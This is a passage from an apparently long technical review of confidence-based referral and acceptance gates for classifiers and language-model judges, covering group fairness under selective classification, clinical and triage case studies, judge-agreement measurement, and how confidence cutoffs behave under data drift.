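| Average margin | Accuracy on all inputs | Accuracy on certain inputs | Gap | Share of inputs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 96% | 24 points | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 12 points | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | −12 points | 33% |

In the last group, most of the model's confident predictions are wrong, so referring the uncertain inputs lowers accuracy on the rest. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions that includes the bell curve, a group's accuracy rises with the cutoff if the model is right on at least half of the group's inputs before any are referred, and falls otherwise.

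A gap limit of 15 points would block the best group and pass the other two, including the one where the model is less accurate when it is certain than when it is uncertain. Because the limit sets only a maximum, an operator should also treat a negative gap as a failure.

Even when referral helps a weak group, it tends to help the others more. To match the neutral benchmark, the weak group must make up at least as large a share of the least confident predictions as it does of the errors. In the earlier example, its error rate is six times that of the others, so its inputs would have to be at least six times as likely to be among the least confident. Jones and colleagues simulated many pairs of groups and found that the weak group rarely met this condition.

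The theory does not explain some of the results. On the bird photographs and the X-rays, the model was right on more than half of the weakest group, yet accuracy rose and then fell. In both cases, the margins had a longer tail of confident errors than the theorem allows for.

An operator can't use these groups as gate categories, because each depends on the true label. Accuracy among blond men is recall, and a gate on precision could miss the problem. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. If a model got every one of them wrong and labeled half of all photographs "not blond", the precision of that label would drop by less than 2 percentage points.

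### Two training methods and what they cost

Jones and colleagues propose evening out accuracy across groups before relying on confidence. They retrained the models with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss in the worst group instead of the average loss. The groups then had similar accuracy without any referral. As the cutoff rose, accuracy in the weakest groups consistently improved at close to the neutral rate, with small shortfalls on the birds and the X-rays.

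Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so developers have to know in advance which groups matter. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) point out in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* that it may also reduce overall performance. Their alternative trains a separate predictor for each patient group, and another network sets the weight given to each predictor and to the clinician. They report better trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and clinicians' workload on several medical datasets. The system still needs group labels for training, but not when it is used on patients.

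Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency*, work on the scores instead. Their criterion, sufficiency, requires that among inputs with the same score, the correct label doesn't depend on the group, so one mapping can calibrate the scores for every group. They prove that, for two labels and scores calibrated in this way, neither accuracy nor precision falls in any group as the cutoff rises. Accuracy doesn't fall because it equals average confidence when scores are calibrated, and a higher cutoff removes only the least confident inputs. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) extends the idea to models that predict numbers, where each group's average squared error falls as the system refers more inputs.

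This protects every group from harm, but it doesn't guarantee that the groups' accuracies converge. Suppose half of group A's predictions have a calibrated confidence of 0.6 and half have 1.0, while group B's are split evenly between 0.6 and 0.7. Accuracy is 80% in A and 65% in B. A confidence cutoff of 0.65 raises accuracy to 100% in A and 70% in B, so the gap grows from 15 points to 30. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) makes the related point that applying one cutoff to group-calibrated scores generally doesn't produce decisions that satisfy sufficiency. Its solution uses the person's group at decision time and sometimes randomizes the decision, which many operators would find hard to defend.

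To train for sufficiency, Lee and colleagues fit a separate predictor for each group on the model's learned features. They penalize the model when a group's own predictor does better than a randomly chosen group's predictor, since that means the same features imply different things in different groups. The table compares the results with standard training and group DRO. The first figure in each cell is accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage, and the second is the average difference in precision between two groups.

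| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 93.1%, 22.0 points | 91.1%, 11.6 points | 88.7%, 2.1 points |
| CelebA | 85.2%, 9.4 points | 96.5%, 1.8 points | 97.5%, 1.3 points |
| CivilComments | 88.8%, 2.6 points | 94.4%, 1.3 points | 94.3%, 1.0 points |
| CheXpert-device | 92.9%, 6.4 points | 93.3%, 8.0 points | 93.4%, 3.1 points |

Sufficiency gave the smallest difference on every dataset. On the census records it also lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, although Lee and colleagues had made that dataset an extreme case by deleting all but 50 of the high earners of one sex. Standard training directly optimizes average performance, so its 11-point deficit on CelebA may be due more to a weak baseline than to the strength of the remedies.

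Lee and colleagues found that group DRO widened the difference in precision on the X-rays between patients with and without a support device. This doesn't necessarily contradict Jones and colleagues, who measured recall for patients who had fluid and no device, because improving one measure needn't improve the other. *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (2024) notes that when a true label is more common in one group than another, sufficiency and equal error rates for each true label generally can't both hold. A hospital may therefore be unable to equalize both precision and recall across groups.

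### A CT study with a 35-point gap

*Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (Mali, Salahuddin and colleagues, 2026) gives a clinical example of splitting inputs into certain and uncertain. The model is designed to detect colorectal cancer that has spread to the liver. The researchers trained five copies on different parts of the data, averaged their five probabilities to get the prediction, and treated disagreement among the copies as uncertainty. The test set had 930 patients.

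Balanced accuracy averages the share of patients with metastases whom the model flags and the share of patients without metastases whom it clears. Giving everyone the same answer would score 0.50. The model's balanced accuracy was 0.83 for all patients, 0.86 for the 80% with the most certain predictions, and 0.51 for the other 20%.

The model was right on more than half of the uncertain patients, despite the last figure of 0.51. It made 163 errors in total. If its ordinary accuracy on the certain patients was also about 86%, roughly 104 of the errors were among them, which leaves about 59 among the 186 uncertain patients, or 68% accuracy. The interval around 0.51 is very narrow, at 0.50 to 0.53, which suggests that the model gave nearly all the uncertain patients the same answer. It could still rank them to some extent. Given one uncertain patient with metastases and one without, it assigned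 the higher probability to the one with metastases 74% of the time, compared with 91% for certain patients. A different decision threshold might therefore have done better on the uncertain group.

The gap is 35 points in balanced accuracy, 17 in ranking, and about 18 in ordinary accuracy. A 15-point limit blocks the model on all three measures, while a 20-point limit blocks it only on balanced accuracy. An operator who sets a gap limit has to choose the measure beforehand, because that choice can determine whether the model is blocked.

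Under a referral rule, doctors would handle the uncertain patients, so the model's accuracy of 0.51 on them would not matter. The relevant figure is its accuracy of 0.86 on the rest, which meets a floor of 80% but not one of 90%. Referring a fifth of the patients would remove about 36% of the errors, compared with 20% if the hospital picked the patients at random. The uncertainty score is therefore useful, but the model would still be wrong about one in seven of the remaining patients. The large gap in accuracy makes the split look more effective than it is, because most of the errors are in predictions classed as certain.

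Results also varied between the four hospitals that supplied most of the data. When the model predicted metastases, it was right 79% of the time at one Polish hospital but 29% at Umeå in Sweden, where only 8 of 121 test patients had them. Its "no metastases" predictions at Umeå were right about 96% of the time, enough to meet a 95% floor on measured accuracy, even though it missed half of the patients with metastases. That share is very uncertain because it is based on only eight patients. Mali and colleagues split patients by certainty only for the whole test set, so the study doesn't show whether certainty is equally informative at each hospital.

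The gap between small and large lesions was even wider than the gap between certain and uncertain inputs. A companion model that locates individual lesions found 30% of those in the smallest quarter by size and 98% of those in the largest quarter. A hospital could use lesion size to audit the system, but not to decide which patients to refer, because a lesion's size is known only after someone has found it.

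### How an acceptance gate chose the worse model

In the experiments above, the trouble lay in the scores or in the groups. Bayizere (2026), in *KinyaMed*, describes a case where the acceptance rule itself was at fault. The project set out to sort patients' written messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, into critical, urgent and routine. Its gate had one condition, that recall for critical messages be at least 95%, because missing a critical patient is the worst error. Nobody has used the system with patients, but the gate did give verdicts on models during development:

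| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, critical | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| Precision, critical | 53.4% | 66.3% |
| Recall, urgent | 0.8% | 49.6% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Original gate | Pass | Fail |

The first model labelled 7,633 of the 7,793 urgent messages as critical. This over-triage defeats the purpose of sorting, since the critical patients end up in a queue with almost everyone else. The model passed the gate because applying the label "critical" more freely can only raise recall for critical messages, and the rule had no penalty for over-triage.

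Bayizere compares the model with a baseline that labels every critical or urgent message as critical, which requires no skill at telling the two classes apart. The baseline's precision is 53.5%, since 8,962 of the 16,755 messages are truly critical. The approved model's precision was slightly lower. An existing automatic check for this kind of failure missed it because the check looked for precision below a fixed 50%. The baseline's precision depends on the mix of messages, so an operator has to recompute it for each validation sample.

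A floor on the precision of each predicted class would have caught the problem. Based on the published rates, the first model labeled about 280 messages "urgent" and was right on about 65 of them. A precision floor also addresses the original worry about missed critical patients, because any critical message the model misses must have been labeled "urgent" or "routine". Those two labels could have high floors and "critical" a lower one, depending on how harmful each error is.

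### Why a floor on macro-F1 protects so little

Bayizere replaced the gate with three conditions. The model must still reach 95% recall for critical messages, its precision for them must beat the no-skill strategy by 10 points, and its macro-F1 must be above 2/3. F1 combines a class's precision *P* and recall *R* into one number:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

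The threshold of 2/3 comes from a short argument. With three classes, the F1 scores add up to three times the macro-F1, *M*. The two best classes can contribute at most 1 each, so the weakest class must have an F1 of at least

3*M* − 2

At *M* = 2/3 this is zero. A model above the threshold must therefore have an F1 above zero on every class, but its lowest F1 can still be very close to zero. With a macro-F1 of 0.672, the weakest class could have an F1 of 0.016, the same as the first model's F1 on urgent messages. That model is still well below the new floor, mainly because its F1 on critical messages was only about 0.69.

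A floor on macro-F1 guarantees less about each class as the number of classes grows. With *k* classes and a macro-F1 of *M*, the lowest possible F1 in any one class is *kM* − (*k* − 1), so a model with 20 classes could have a macro-F1 of 0.95 and an F1 of zero in one of them. To guarantee an F1 of 0.90 in every class, the floor on macro-F1 would have to be 0.967 with three classes and 0.995 with 20. Setting a floor on each class's F1 is simpler. But a class with perfect recall can reach an F1 of 0.90 with a precision of only 82%, so an operator who cares about precision should set the floor on precision directly.

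The new gate blocks the first model on both added conditions. It also blocks the second, which meets both conditions but falls short on critical recall. That may be the right outcome, but the test data are too limited to establish that. The 17,942 test messages are variations on nine sentences, of which four are critical, four urgent and one routine. If a model got all four critical sentences right, the 95% lower bound on its recall would be 47%. Bayizere calculates that showing recall above 91% would take 365 distinct critical messages, assuming a true recall of 95%. Bayizere offers the figures as evidence about the gate, not the models. The flaw in the gate doesn't depend on the sample, because any model can raise its recall for one class at the expense of another.

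### What datasets with known groups can establish

CelebA is a clear counterexample to the claim that referral helps everyone, but these experiments don't show how often referral hurts a group in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues chose datasets on which models were already known to rely on irrelevant features, and some of these datasets are partly artificial. They selected the X-rays so that the presence of a device matched the diagnosis in 90% of training examples. The bird dataset consists of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A company's customer messages might contain no misleading correlation this strong, or a worse one that nobody has noticed.

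Label errors also limit how well these datasets can measure accuracy on very confident predictions. After group DRO training, accuracy dropped in two MultiNLI groups at the strictest cutoffs. The researchers inspected the 20 examples from those groups on which the model was most confident and found that 17 were mislabeled. An operator testing a 99% accuracy floor should expect the same problem and recheck confident "errors" by hand before blocking a category.

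The largest difference from practice is that the researchers had a record of which X-rays showed a support device. This let them see that referral hardly helped untreated patients. Without that record, a hospital would have seen only the average, which improved with every increase in the cutoff.

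## Experiments with language models as labellers and judges

Many teams now use language models to label data and to grade other models' answers. If the labelling model's mistakes cluster in one category, conclusions about that category can be badly wrong even when overall accuracy looks fine. A reliability check can also mislead when operators treat the model's labels as the correct answers. Suppose a system is right on 80% of inputs in some category, and the grader accepts all the right answers but also half of the wrong ones. Measured accuracy is then 90%, so the category passes a 90% floor even though its true accuracy is ten points below it.

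### A category gate for data from scientific papers

*VerifiedLab* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a category gate to decide which data a team of AI agents may reason from. The data come from 10,258 papers on perovskite solar cells. GPT-5 mini filled in 97 fields about the best device in each paper. Two judges, GPT-5 mini again and OpenAI's o3, then checked every field. A category's reliability is the average of the accuracies the two judges reported.

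The main text ranks the seven categories instead of scoring them:

| Category | Judged accuracy | Used to look for known trends | Used to predict efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | Near the ceiling | No | No |
| Cell definition | Near the ceiling | Yes | Yes |
| Device fabrication | Near the ceiling | Yes | Yes |
| Electrical performance | Near the ceiling | Yes | Only as the target |
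| Device layers | Lower | Yes | Yes |
| Material synthesis | Lower | No | Yes |
| Stability | Lowest | No | No |

Yao and colleagues allow a field into an analysis only if its category's reliability is "high enough", but the main text gives no threshold. They left stability out of both analyses. Papers often report stability tests only in a figure or a supplement, and models tended to output test conditions that the paper had not specified. Without a threshold, a weak category can still be admitted. Yao and colleagues name synthesis as one of the two weakest categories, yet they used its fields to help predict efficiency. This may be harmless, since a predictive model can learn to ignore noisy inputs, but a stated floor for each use would have made the choice explicit.

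The evidence for the reliability figures is weaker than it seems. Experts annotated 150 papers, and on samples from these, judges with written rules about equivalent values disagreed with the experts on only a few decisions per thousand. But in that test the judges could compare each extracted value with the expert's. Almost none of the 10,258 papers have expert values, so the judges presumably had to check against the paper itself, which is harder. The two judges' figures differ by less than one point in every category, but this is weak reassurance because averages can match while the judges disagree on individual fields, and one judge is the model that extracted the data. Yao and colleagues recommend that people re-audit a sample.

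Accuracy also overstates performance here, because a blank field counts as correct when the paper gives no value. On the 100 papers that experts annotated in full, a record with every field blank would score 36.4%. Precision, the share of filled-in values that are correct, is a better measure for a gate. It was lower than recall in every category but one, because the model wrote a wrong value more often than it missed one given in the paper.

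### How merging labels raised agreement from 45% to 85%

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied how 14 language models reply when a user disputes their answer. A judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled 32,340 replies in four ways, which the paper calls layers. One expert labelled 320 of the replies, and a second expert labelled 100 of those.

| Layer | Labels | Judge matches first expert | Experts match each other |
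|---|---|---|---|
| Claim outcome | Maintained, modified, abandoned, replaced | 70.9% | 69.0% |
| Authority | Model, outside source, user | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Social strategy | Validates the user, neutral, resists | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Evidence | None, reasoning, general appeal, named source | 79.7% | 70.0% |

Where the two experts agreed, the judge gave the same label in 84% to 96% of cases in every layer except claim outcome, where the figure was 44.9%. The experts agreed on claim outcome for 69 of 100 replies, and the judge matched them on about 31 of those 69 (95% interval 34% to 57%).

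This figure is oddly low. Across all 320 replies, the judge matched the first expert about 227 times. It can have done so at most 62 times within the subset of 100, on those 31 replies and the 31 where the experts disagreed, so it must have matched the first expert on at least 75% of the other 220. Cases on which two people agree are usually easier, and the paper doesn't explain why the judge did so much worse on the ones in this subset.

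Agreement rose to 85.2% when Alnasser and colleagues merged the four labels into two, counting "maintained" and "modified" as keeping the claim and "abandoned" and "replaced" as dropping it. Most of the disagreement had been about how much the claim had been revised. In one example, a model gives the date in 1989 when the Berlin Wall fell. After the user objects, it says that the wall was "opened" and that demolition came later. The published label is "modified", but "maintained" would also be defensible because the model keeps the date. After the merge, both labels count as keeping the claim, so choosing between them no longer affects agreement.

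An increase of this kind is weak evidence by itself. On a fixed set of replies, merging can never lower agreement, because labels that matched before still match afterwards, and merging all four would produce 100%. The two-way labels are also lopsided. By the judge's own count, 83% of all replies kept the claim, so a judge that always answered "kept" might match people about that often. A fairer measure is Cohen's kappa,

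κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Over the 320 replies, merging raised κ between the judge and the first expert from 0.52 to 0.67, so the judge does have real skill at telling kept claims from dropped ones.

With merged labels, however, approval covers only the coarser question. The paper's main result is that models maintain their claim in 65% of replies and soften it in 18%. If the labels were merged, the paper could report only that models keep the claim, softened or not, in 83% of replies. The finding that 59% of apologies come with an unchanged claim depends on the same fine distinction, and Alnasser and colleagues advise more caution about results at that level.

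An operator with a failing category will be tempted to try other definitions until one passes. Four labels can be merged in 13 ways without collapsing them all into one, and picking the best of 13 on the same 69 replies would exploit luck, just as picking the best of 13 prompts would. Merging two labels is reasonable when the system would take the same action for both, but the operator should then measure agreement on fresh examples. Clarifying a vague rule, as Nakamura and colleagues did, can raise agreement without losing detail.

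Averages over the layers also hide differences between them. A second judge, GPT-5.4 mini, matched the first expert on 81.9% of labels overall, almost the same as Llama's 82.2%, but it was five points worse on claim outcome and about three points better on evidence. Although the authority layer's figure was 91.2%, its macro-F1 was only 0.64. If F1 for the most common of its three labels was about 0.95, the other two averaged less than 0.5.

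### Judges that are consistent and wrong

Repeating a question is an easy way to test a judge because it needs no human labels. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared this test with human ratings. Nine people scored 300 answers from a small GPT-2 model on a scale from 0 to 100, and two locally run judges scored each answer three times.

LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340. The human raters agreed closely with one another (average pairwise correlation 0.967), so noise in their ratings can't explain the low correlations. LLaMA-3-8B was more consistent but less accurate, and scored answers 23 points too high on average, compared with about 10 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

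The correlations varied widely between categories:

| Category (60 answers each) | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Instruction following | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Writing | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Neither judge is better in every category, and an operator who picked Qwen for its higher overall correlation might get the worse judge of instruction following. But each category has only 60 answers to 20 questions, so only the largest differences are meaningful. Both judges are small models from 2024, and stronger ones may agree better with people. The limits of the consistency test apply to models of any size, because a judge with a fixed bias will repeat it.

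### How a coarse score limits the cutoffs

Suppose a model labels 1,000 messages and states its confidence in each label, but uses only three numbers. These results are invented:

| Stated confidence | Messages | Right | Coverage if the cutoff is here | Accuracy of accepted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 564 (94%) | 60% | 94.0% |
| 0.90 | 250 | 220 (88%) | 85% | 92.2% |
| 0.80 | 150 | 105 (70%) | 100% | 88.9% |

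No cutoff meets a 95% accuracy floor on the certain subset. Some of the 600 messages at the top may be much safer than others, but the score can't separate them. An operator with enough reviewers for a quarter of the messages has to refer either 15% or 40%.

Real scores are often this coarse. Across the 25 pairings of model and benchmark that Sun and colleagues tested, stated confidence had a median of six usable levels, and the most common level typically held 58% of the cases. Asking for three decimal places lowered the quality of the ranking in all six pairings they tried, and in one the ranking was worse than random scores would give.

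Combining answers to ten sub-questions raised the median number of score levels from 6 to 228, but at an error limit of 5%, the combined score allowed higher coverage than stated confidence in only 11 of the 25 pairings. It tended to help weak models, but it sometimes ranked strong models' answers less well than their stated confidence did.

Some models also return the probability of the first word of the answer. For GPT-4o mini, most of these probabilities were above 0.99. When the researchers rescaled them to spread them out, coverage at a 5% error limit rose from 0–5% to 63–75%. The rescaling didn't change the ranking of the answers. It helped because the researchers used only 200 evenly spaced cutoffs, and too few of them fell among the crowded scores. Being able to set a cutoff of 0.9995 would have made the rescaling unnecessary.

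### Repeated votes as a confidence score

Another common score is the share of votes for the winning label when the same model answers many times. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) tested this score on A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and records which one does better. The study comes from Squoosh, a company that sells predictions of A/B test results. The judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, received screenshots of both versions and voted 16 to 20 times on the winner. The margin is the difference between the two vote counts, divided by their total.

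| Smallest margin accepted | Coverage | κ, all 330 tests | κ, tests with a statistically significant winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.14 | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
| 0.6 | 49% | 0.29 | 0.31 (0.03 to 0.56) |
| 0.8 | 38% | 0.30 | 0.27 (−0.05 to 0.56) |
| 1 (unanimous) | 25% | 0.27 | 0.17 (−0.15 to 0.49) |

Referring the close votes seems to help, but stricter cutoffs don't improve results further. Only one of the four intervals in the last column excludes zero, and Dooskin acknowledges choosing the cutoff for that interval after seeing the results.

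A preregistered check of the unanimity cutoff didn't confirm its benefit. The check used 109 A/B tests that had played no part in calibrating the cutoff, though an earlier run with different settings had already scored about 103 of them. The judge made 33 unanimous calls and got 25 right, for a κ of −0.10. The new version of the page had won in 31 of the 33 cases, so always choosing it would have been right 94% of the time. The judge was right on 25 of its 27 calls for the new version and on none of its six calls for the old one. Its measured precision of 93% on "new version wins" would meet a 90% floor, but is no better than always choosing the new version. Dooskin calls the result inconclusive, since 33 calls are too few to rule out a useful gate.

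Unanimity means little here because the votes are far from independent. If *n* votes on the same test have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Dooskin measured correlations of 0.34 to 0.51, which makes 16 votes worth about two. When an earlier run had also covered a test, the unanimous calls matched it 31 times out of 31. A different Gemini model agreed with the first at a κ of 0.74, while each agreed with the real winners at only about 0.2. The near-identical averages of the two judges in *VerifiedLab* deserve the same suspicion.

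Votes also produce a coarse score, and the same cutoff can require different levels of agreement depending on the number of votes. Nine votes allow only five margins, so a margin of at least 0.6 requires a vote of 8 to 1, or 89% agreement. With 20 votes, the same cutoff requires 16 to 4, or 80%. An operator who reduces the number of votes to save money should therefore measure accuracy at the cutoff again.

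### Scores trained on graded answers

A third option is to train a score on answers already graded as right or wrong. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) did this in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* for Gemma 2, a model with about two billion parameters that answered 81% of 10,705 test questions correctly. Their score applies a linear formula to the model's internal state after the last word of its answer. They also trained scores that use only the text, for models whose internal state isn't accessible. The table gives the share of answers each score could accept while keeping a target accuracy.

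| Score | 90% accuracy | 95% accuracy | 97% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the internal state | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Trained on text (random forest) | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Average probability of the answer's words | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Separate judging call to the same model | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two scores took only 13 and 8 distinct values. No cutoff on stated confidence, however high, selected a group of answers that was 90% accurate. Both scores still had a lower calibration error than the trained scores, because they stayed close to the model's average accuracy for nearly every answer. The judge was the same small model grading its own work, and a larger judge might do much better.

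A 20-point gap limit would block the internal-state score, the better of the two trained scores in the table. At the 95% target, the answers it refers are 57% accurate, a gap of 38 points. The random forest refers far more answers, and 76% of those are right, so its gap is 19 points, within the limit.

The 62.1% figure mostly reflects one kind of question, because about 98.5% of the test questions came from SQuAD, where a supplied passage contains the answer. The other 164 came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Given one right and one wrong answer, the internal-state score ranked the right one higher 88% of the time overall but only 62% of the time on TruthfulQA, with an interval of 53% to 70%. The judging call ranked the right one higher 66% of the time on TruthfulQA. An operator who approved the score based on its overall results would know almost nothing about how it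 handles misconceptions. On six other datasets, an operator using the score could accept only 20.7% of answers at 95% accuracy, even with a new cutoff chosen on those same answers, though no other score exceeded 0.4%.

### A rule that can return no cutoff

Choosing a cutoff after seeing the results invites the problem that Dooskin ran into. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, fixed the rule before anyone reviewed a label. The study concerns removing mathematics problems from training data when they also appear in the tests used to score models. Its cutoffs apply to how similar two texts are, but the same rule would work for confidence scores:

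1. List the candidate cutoffs in advance, here five values from 0.80 to 0.98.
2. Have two people label a sample of matches without seeing the scores, and settle their disagreements with a further review.
3. Count every match that remains "uncertain" as an error.
4. Choose the lowest cutoff with a precision of at least 90%.
5. If none qualifies, report the failure and leave the target unchanged.

Xin reported that no similarity cutoff qualified, and none came close, with precision ranging from 5% to 21%. The published figures suggest that none could have qualified, because every candidate rule also removed problems that shared enough wording with a test problem. Those wording matches were right only 18% of the time, and they included so many false matches that total precision couldn't have exceeded about 45% at any similarity cutoff. Preregistration therefore prevented a lenient choice, but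 the test couldn't show whether similarity alone would have worked.

Step 3 can determine whether a policy passes. Another policy in the study, which relied partly on a language model's case-by-case decisions, had a precision of 95.5% on the same sample with uncertain matches left out and 81.2% with them counted as errors, so it would pass a 90% floor only if they were left out. Counting them as errors is the safer default for approving automatic action. It also gives the operator a reason to resolve uncertain cases, whereas leaving them out rewards reviewers for marking hard cases "uncertain".

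### Intervals with 159 to 183 examples

Even well-known benchmarks contain few examples of some categories. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tested judges on RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four answers. The table compares two ways of using GPT-5.4 as the judge. The first scores each answer once, and the second averages eight scores per answer and adds a sentence to the prompt about what matters in that category.

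| Category | Examples | One score | Eight scores and added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 441 | 87.3% ± 3.2 | 93.2% ± 2.5 |
| Factuality | 475 | 76.4% ± 3.8 | 89.1% ± 2.8 |
| Focus | 495 | 70.1% ± 4.1 | 82.8% ± 3.4 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 61.2% ± 6.8 | 79.2% ± 5.9 |
| Precise instructions | 159 | 34.0% ± 7.6 | 48.8% ± 7.8 |
| All | 1,753 | 71.7% ± 2.1 | 83.6% ± 1.7 |

The improved judge meets an 80% accuracy floor overall but clearly fails it on precise instructions. For mathematics, the interval runs from 73% to 85%, so 183 examples are too few to show whether the judge meets the floor. The accuracy gap between certain and uncertain inputs would be even harder to measure. If an operator split the 159 instruction examples evenly into certain and uncertain inputs, the gap would have a margin of error of about ±16 points.

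Large differences are still detectable in samples of this size. With eight scores per answer, the added sentence raised the overall accuracy of another judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 82.7% to 83.4%, but lowered its accuracy on mathematics from 89.0% to 75.3%, a drop much larger than sampling error would explain. The same sentence had raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on mathematics. An operator who looked only at average accuracy would have adopted the change for both models.

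Averaging helps partly because it gives a finer score. The judge rates each answer with a whole number from 1 to 10, and a tie for first place counts as an error. With one score per answer, 20.4% of examples ended in a tie. Averaging eight scores cut the share of ties to 4.5% and raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, without the added sentence. The variance of the eight scores was much less useful as a sign of confidence. Given one correct and one incorrect judgment, it would identify the incorrect one only about 60% of the time.

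### What accuracy means when people disagree

Human labels also contain mistakes, which limit measured accuracy. If two people answer yes-or-no questions and each independently gets 10% wrong, they will agree on 82% of the questions. A judge that made no mistakes would match either person on only 90%, and would almost certainly fail a 90% floor applied to a lower confidence bound. A judge that made some of the same mistakes as the person labelling the data could score higher than a judge that made none.

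People and models that have absorbed the same ideas may make the same mistakes. Dooskin asked 15 practitioners to predict the winners of 50 A/B tests with statistically significant results. They agreed with one another at a κ of 0.53 but were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance. A judge validated against their consensus might score well and still be useless for predicting sales. Where an outcome eventually becomes known, the operator should measure accuracy against it, provided the outcome is itself reliable. In the catalogue Dooskin used, 44% of the recorded winners came from tests without a statistically significant result.

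Labels often can't be checked against a later outcome. Whether a reply "modified" a claim or "maintained" it is a matter of judgment, so it is natural to compare a judge's agreement with an expert to the agreement between two experts. Alnasser and colleagues' judge matched the first expert about as often as the second expert did on claim outcome, and more often on evidence. The two agreement rates come from different numbers of replies, but they support using the judge in place of a second person. They don't show that either the judge or the second person meets a 90% accuracy floor.

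Accuracy is higher when measured only where people agree, because this leaves out the hard cases. In the evidence layer, the experts agreed on 70 of 100 replies. If the judge was right on 84% to 96% of those, counting the disputed replies as errors, as Xin's rule does with uncertain ones, would put its accuracy at 59% to 67% across all 100. That is harsh, since some of the judge's labels on disputed replies are surely reasonable, but a live system would have to label those replies too, without knowing which ones people would dispute. Even a perfect judge could reach only 70% in this layer unless the labels became clearer.

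## Tests of whether an approval survives new data or a new model

An approval is based on one model's accuracy on one sample of inputs. Later, the inputs or the right answers may change, or the operator may switch to a cheaper model. Researchers who deliberately made such changes found that a confidence cutoff can stop working as intended even when average accuracy barely changes.

### When higher confidence stops meaning higher accuracy

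In selective use, the operator counts on accuracy rising as the cutoff rises and coverage falls. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that raising the cutoff never lowers accuracy if and only if, for every cutoff, predictions in any band of scores just below it are no more accurate, on average, than predictions above it. Raising the cutoff removes one such band, so accuracy falls exactly when the removed band was more accurate than the predictions that remain.

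Suppose a model is right on 60 of 100 low-confidence inputs, 95 of 100 medium-confidence inputs and 90 of 100 high-confidence inputs. Referring the low band raises accuracy on the remaining inputs from 82% to 92.5%, but referring the medium band as well lowers it to 90%. The certain subset is more accurate than the uncertain one at both cutoffs, so an operator who measured only the gap between them would miss this drop.

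Doku's other condition is stricter and concerns individual inputs. The model must be at least as likely to be right on an input as on any input with a lower score. This guarantees the band condition but isn't necessary for it, because averages can hide some misranked inputs. Doku tests it with a rank correlation, which is a loose test because the correlation can be slightly positive even when many pairs are misranked. Comparing accuracy between bands is more informative.

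Neither condition requires a particular level of accuracy. In a test on 10,000 hospital stays, accuracy rose steadily across five confidence bands, from 23% to 94%. But the model was right on only 35% of stays overall, and a confidence cutoff that gave 93% accuracy covered 3% of them.

Doku tested the effect of changing data with 100,000 ratings and a model that predicts how a user will rate a movie. One test held out new users, another held out new movies, and a third trained the model on early ratings and tested it on later ones. The table shows the root-mean-square error (the typical size of the error, so lower is better) for the predictions that remain after referral.

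| Test data | Confidence signal | None referred | 10% referred | 25% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users | Number of ratings for the movie | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.012 |
| New movies | Number of ratings by the user | 1.068 | 1.063 | 1.062 |
| Later ratings | Smaller of the two counts | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 |
| Later ratings | Random | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.028 |
| Later ratings | Predicted chance of a large error | 1.027 | 1.022 | 1.016 |
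| Later ratings | How recent the earlier ratings are | 1.027 | 1.017 | 1.018 |
| Later ratings | Agreement among five models | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 |

Using the number of past ratings to choose which predictions to refer worked when the difficulty was missing data. It failed on the time-based split, where referring a quarter of the predictions left the rest slightly worse than before. A user with a long history has a high count even if their taste has since changed. Agreement among five models worked best. Combining the counts with the recency signal did worse than the recency signal alone, with an error of 1.043 or 1.032 at 25% referral, depending on the method.

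The error varied from 1.024 to 1.028 with the random signal alone, so these reversals of 0.001 or 0.002 mean little. Doku acknowledges that the evidence for failure under drift comes mainly from this one dataset.

Updating the cutoffs on recent data didn't help. Doku divided the later ratings into four blocks and reset the cutoffs after each one. In the three blocks where recent data were available, the error at 15% referral was within 0.001 of the error with fixed cutoffs. New cutoffs, like ordinary recalibration, can't fix a signal that ranks inputs badly.

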